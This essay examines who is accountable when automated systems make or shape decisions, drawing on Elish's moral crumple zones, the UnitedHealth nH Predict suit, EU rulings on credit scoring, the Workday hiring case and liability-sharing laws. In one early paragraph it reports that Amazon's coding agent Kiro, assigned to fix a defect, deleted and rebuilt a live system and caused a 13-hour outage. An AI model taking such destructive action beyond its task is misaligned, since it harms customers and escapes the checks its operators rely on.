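A claimant who learns that a named reviewer approved her wrongful denial will naturally blame him. He is then in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control-room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. Although the valve was stuck open, many accounts of the accident focused on the operators' mistakes.

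*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a recent case. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' cloud spending. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That is partly fair, since somebody granted those permissions. But Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes applied only to human engineers, and the engineer was not solely responsible for the failure to extend it to agents.

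Medsker and Virmani argue that companies often use a required review step to protect themselves from liability. For a review to be real, they say, the reviewer needs to know why the system proposes something, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. The reviewer also needs enough time and a power to refuse that the system can't bypass. The invented agency's reviewers don't have enough time, so their review fails this test whatever their screens show them.

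In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that regulate how governments use algorithms and found that they rely on people in three ways. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some require that an official be able to override the software, and some require that the official's involvement be "meaningful". Green objects that research shows people oversee algorithms poorly, because they follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. Green also argues that the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt systems they otherwise couldn't defend, while shifting blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who use it.

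Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

An agency could produce that evidence fairly cheaply. The invented agency could slip 100 denials it knows are wrong into the reviewers' pile and count how many they catch. If they catch 15, the agency should not tell claimants that a human checks every decision. If they catch 85, Green's first objection fails at that agency, though the reviewers still can't answer for the cut-off.

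### Who decided that Gene Lokken should leave

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, depends on whether human review took place at all. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program nH Predict for Medicare Advantage patients recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The patient wants to stay until she can manage at home, and the insurer wants to stop paying once she no longer needs daily skilled care. Congress intended these plans to control costs, so the conflict is legitimate and somebody has to settle it.

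Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the insurer used software to override patients' own doctors and knew the software was wrong 90% of the time. It also alleges that UnitedHealth kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

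The company denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay and what help she will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and use the estimate to help schedule reviews of whether care is still necessary. A coordinator can approve more care but can't refuse it. A doubtful case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who the company says decide each case individually without relying on nH Predict.

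Potter explains that the 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that patients got reversed, so it doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. As with Content ID disputes, we can learn little from it about the people who never complained. If the complaint's numbers are right, 200 people would appeal out of every 100,000 denials and 180 of them would win, but nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials.

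The stronger allegation, reported by Potter, is that naviHealth's internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the goal covered a coordinator's patients as a group, and the software projected 20 days for each of 100 people, the coordinator could exceed the projections by only 20 days in total, which is less than the three extra weeks a single patient might need.

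On these facts, the 1% target that a manager chose would determine the trade-off, not anything inside nH Predict. A prediction of 20 days is harmless if staff can ignore it. Even if the insurer is right that only doctors issue refusals, the target could affect the outcome, because coordinators choose when to send a case to a doctor.

Federal Medicare law displaced most of the patients' claims, leaving breach of contract and a related claim of bad faith. The plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the question before the court is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether the target was fair. If a jury finds that doctors did make the decisions, the patients could lose even if the doctors were too strict. The company's best defence is therefore that humans were responsible. But the patients sued the companies and not the doctors,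 so if the doctors are a crumple zone, they haven't yet taken the blame.

The lawsuit has at least made UnitedHealth produce documents. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered it to hand over material on how nH Predict works, who designed it and what they wanted it to do, along with records on staff incentives and the company's internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. The magistrate judge noted a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. It began using both in the same month, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software and how much from the new reviewers.

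Patients also allege that winning an appeal may not help for long, because UnitedHealth then issues a new denial, and keeps doing so until the patient gives up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota summarises this allegation in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

No court has yet allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected patients. A May 2026 scheduling order set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting this and about December 2027 as the earliest trial date. These dates may slip, because in September the judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose further extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The heading of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) shows that two plaintiffs who had been suing in their own names have been replaced by their estates.

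Other insurers face similar suits. Patients suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, one doctor could sign all 12,000 of the invented agency's denials in three hours and 20 minutes.

### When a vendor's score is the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company or agency may not let software alone make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company or agency relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the decision.

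The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A bank could have an employee click "approve" on every refusal and say that a human had decided. The bank might also truthfully say it doesn't know how the score works, while the vendor says it only supplied a number.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that second problem in December 2023. A German woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the woman couldn't get the information from anyone, since the bank didn't have it and SCHUFA wouldn't have to give it.

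The ruling counters the argument that no single company controls the supply chain by making the vendor answerable for the score whenever it in practice determines the deployer's decision. It also makes rubber-stamp review much less useful as a defence, because a reviewer's agreement with almost every low score is good evidence that the bank draws strongly on the scores. The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a bank must draw on them, so a bank that rejects 70% of low scorers is a harder case than one that rejects 99%.

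Legislators elsewhere have the same difficulty with wording. California's SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, uses the phrase "relies primarily". Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026) raises the question of whether a manager who skims an AI-written summary has reviewed anything.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the company used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula wouldn't be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which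 weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

Someone whom the formula correctly classified as a poor risk still has these rights. She can demand an explanation, and from "you would have passed with €200 more income a month" she can learn roughly where the cut-off is. But the company doesn't have to say why it put the cut-off there, and a human can hear her objection, confirm that she is €200 short and refuse her again. Under Article 22, people can therefore get an explanation of a lawful trade-off, but they can usually get a different decision only if there was an error.

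### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

American law has no general equivalent, so the losing side has to fit its complaint into older statutes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but none of the employers.

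Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, applies to employers and their agents. Mobley argues that Workday is an agent because employers gave it part of their hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed, reasoning that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

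An agent acts under somebody's control, and an employer can't see inside Workday's software or direct it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers this objection by arguing that the common law requires only a right of control. Employers can still cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Similarly, a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client doesn't control how the lawyer reasons. Chang would exclude vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring, and that seems a sensible place to draw the line.

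Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In two filings on 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, reports Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and Workday says each chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them. It asked Judge Lin not to let millions of applicants sue as a group. It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

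To join the lawsuit against Workday, people must show that its software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. But a rejected applicant gets a short email and has no way to tell, because Workday and its customers hold the records.

Lin will hear arguments about the class action in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday has also argued that the age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held, HR Dive reports. The outcome matters more than it would have a few years ago, because the US government told its agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves most enforcement to private lawsuits.

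Disparate impact law applies even to software that works exactly as designed. An employer or agent can lose a case even if every score was accurate by the software's own standard, unless it can justify the practice as a business necessity or, in age cases, as reasonable. But the law protects only certain groups. If a threshold turns away good candidates of every race, sex and age at the same rate, none of them can use the law to challenge it, however badly the employer set it.

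### Dividing fault between the companies

In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that addresses how much a vendor and an employer each owe when both did something wrong. According to Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror study, in state discrimination cases where automated technology "materially influenced" an important decision, the law divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to what each did wrong.

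Dividing liability by percentage between the vendor and the deployer should spare the judge from having to pick one when each blames the other. It also gives them a reason to blame each other, because every percentage point that moves to the vendor saves the deployer money. The claimants in *Cahoo* faced a similar problem when contractors said the harm wasn't traceable to them.

Dividing liability can also leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a rejected applicant loses $100,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the start-up that built the software and 40% on the employer. If each pays only its own share and the start-up has gone bankrupt, she gets $40,000. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the employer, which would then have to try to recover the start-up's share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest bringing back that rule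 for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This seems fair, since it was the employer who chose the supplier.

Like Title VII, Colorado's provision covers trade-offs only when they discriminate. It determines who pays once a court has found something unlawful, but it does not help a person who lost under a lawful setting.

Sometimes an existing rule is enough to hold a company responsible. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that his case involved one clear error, one company and a cheap tribunal, a combination people seldom have. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made such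 claims easier, and the EU has delayed the AI Act's main duties until 2027 and 2028.

### Platform workers and the weights

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to making a deployer answer for the setting itself. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and applies to decisions that software makes or supports, so a company can't avoid it by having a person click to approve what the software decided.

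Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision, and the platform must give her a contact person to discuss it with. If she requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

Those are remedies for errors, but the directive also requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters the software uses and their relative importance. A courier could learn that an app ranks people on punctuality and customer ratings, and that punctuality counts for much more. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems, and must evaluate the effects with them at least every two years. Consultation gives the losing side a chance to object to how much a factor counts before anyone loses a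 shift because of it.

The directive also responds to Elish's worry by requiring that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to override it, and by barring the platform from punishing them for doing so. If the allegations about discipline are true, care coordinators at naviHealth would have benefited from that protection.

But the platform can listen to the representatives and then leave the weight unchanged. It must change the system only if the system has infringed someone's rights or risks discriminating, so a lawful trade-off can still go against the workers every time. A shop assistant with an unpredictable rota gets none of these rights, because her employer isn't a digital labour platform, even if its software works in the same way.

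Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for her parliament to pass the law, or rely on Article 22. It will take some years of disputes to find out whether platforms explain their weights usefully or send couriers only general statements.

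### Cost, delay and over-caution

Proper review is expensive, but its cost is small compared with a benefit worth $1,000. To give all 12,000 denials 20 minutes each, the invented agency would need 25 reviewers instead of four. If a reviewer costs $7,500 a month, the extra 21 would cost $157,500 a month, or about $13 per denial. The gain would cover that cost if the reviewers saved 158 people, or 1.3% of those denied, from wrongly losing $1,000 each.

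The problem is that the agency pays the $13 and the claimant gets the $1,000. This is the best argument for liability, because an agency that must compensate people for wrongful denials has a financial reason to find them first. The agency could also spend much less by checking a sample and reserving full reviews for appeals, but people who never appeal would then get help only if someone acted on the sample's results.

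Review also takes time. With four reviewers spending 20 minutes on each denial, the agency's backlog would grow by 10,080 cases every month. The agency could keep paying existing claimants until a reviewer reached their cases, as they would want, but the treasury would then be paying some people who don't qualify. So the rule for payments during the wait is another trade-off setting, and the agency should have to defend it like any other. Lawsuits take far longer. Mobley sued in February 2023, and four years later a judge will still be considering who can join his suit.

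The third worry is that liability makes deployers too cautious, but in automated arbitration, caution towards one party is usually harshness towards the other. Suppose a platform thinks a missed violation is half as bad as a wrongful removal, so it removes posts that are more than two-thirds likely to break the rules. A new law then fines it for every missed violation but never for a wrongful removal. If the fines make a missed violation nine times as bad for the platform as a wrongful removal, it will remove posts that are more than 10% likely to break the rules. The law would protect the people who report posts by making the people who write them lose much more often.

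The same thing could happen in reverse at an insurer that pays damages for wrongful refusals but nothing for wrongful approvals. It would approve more care, some of it useless, and raise everyone's premiums.

Lawmakers can avoid this by letting both losing sides claim against the platform. If a wrongful removal and a missed violation cost the platform the same, it should remove a post only when the post is more likely than not to break the rules. Lawmakers might decide on a different ratio, for instance because leaving up a violent threat does more harm than removing a joke. They would then have chosen the trade-off themselves, and people on either side could ask them to explain it.
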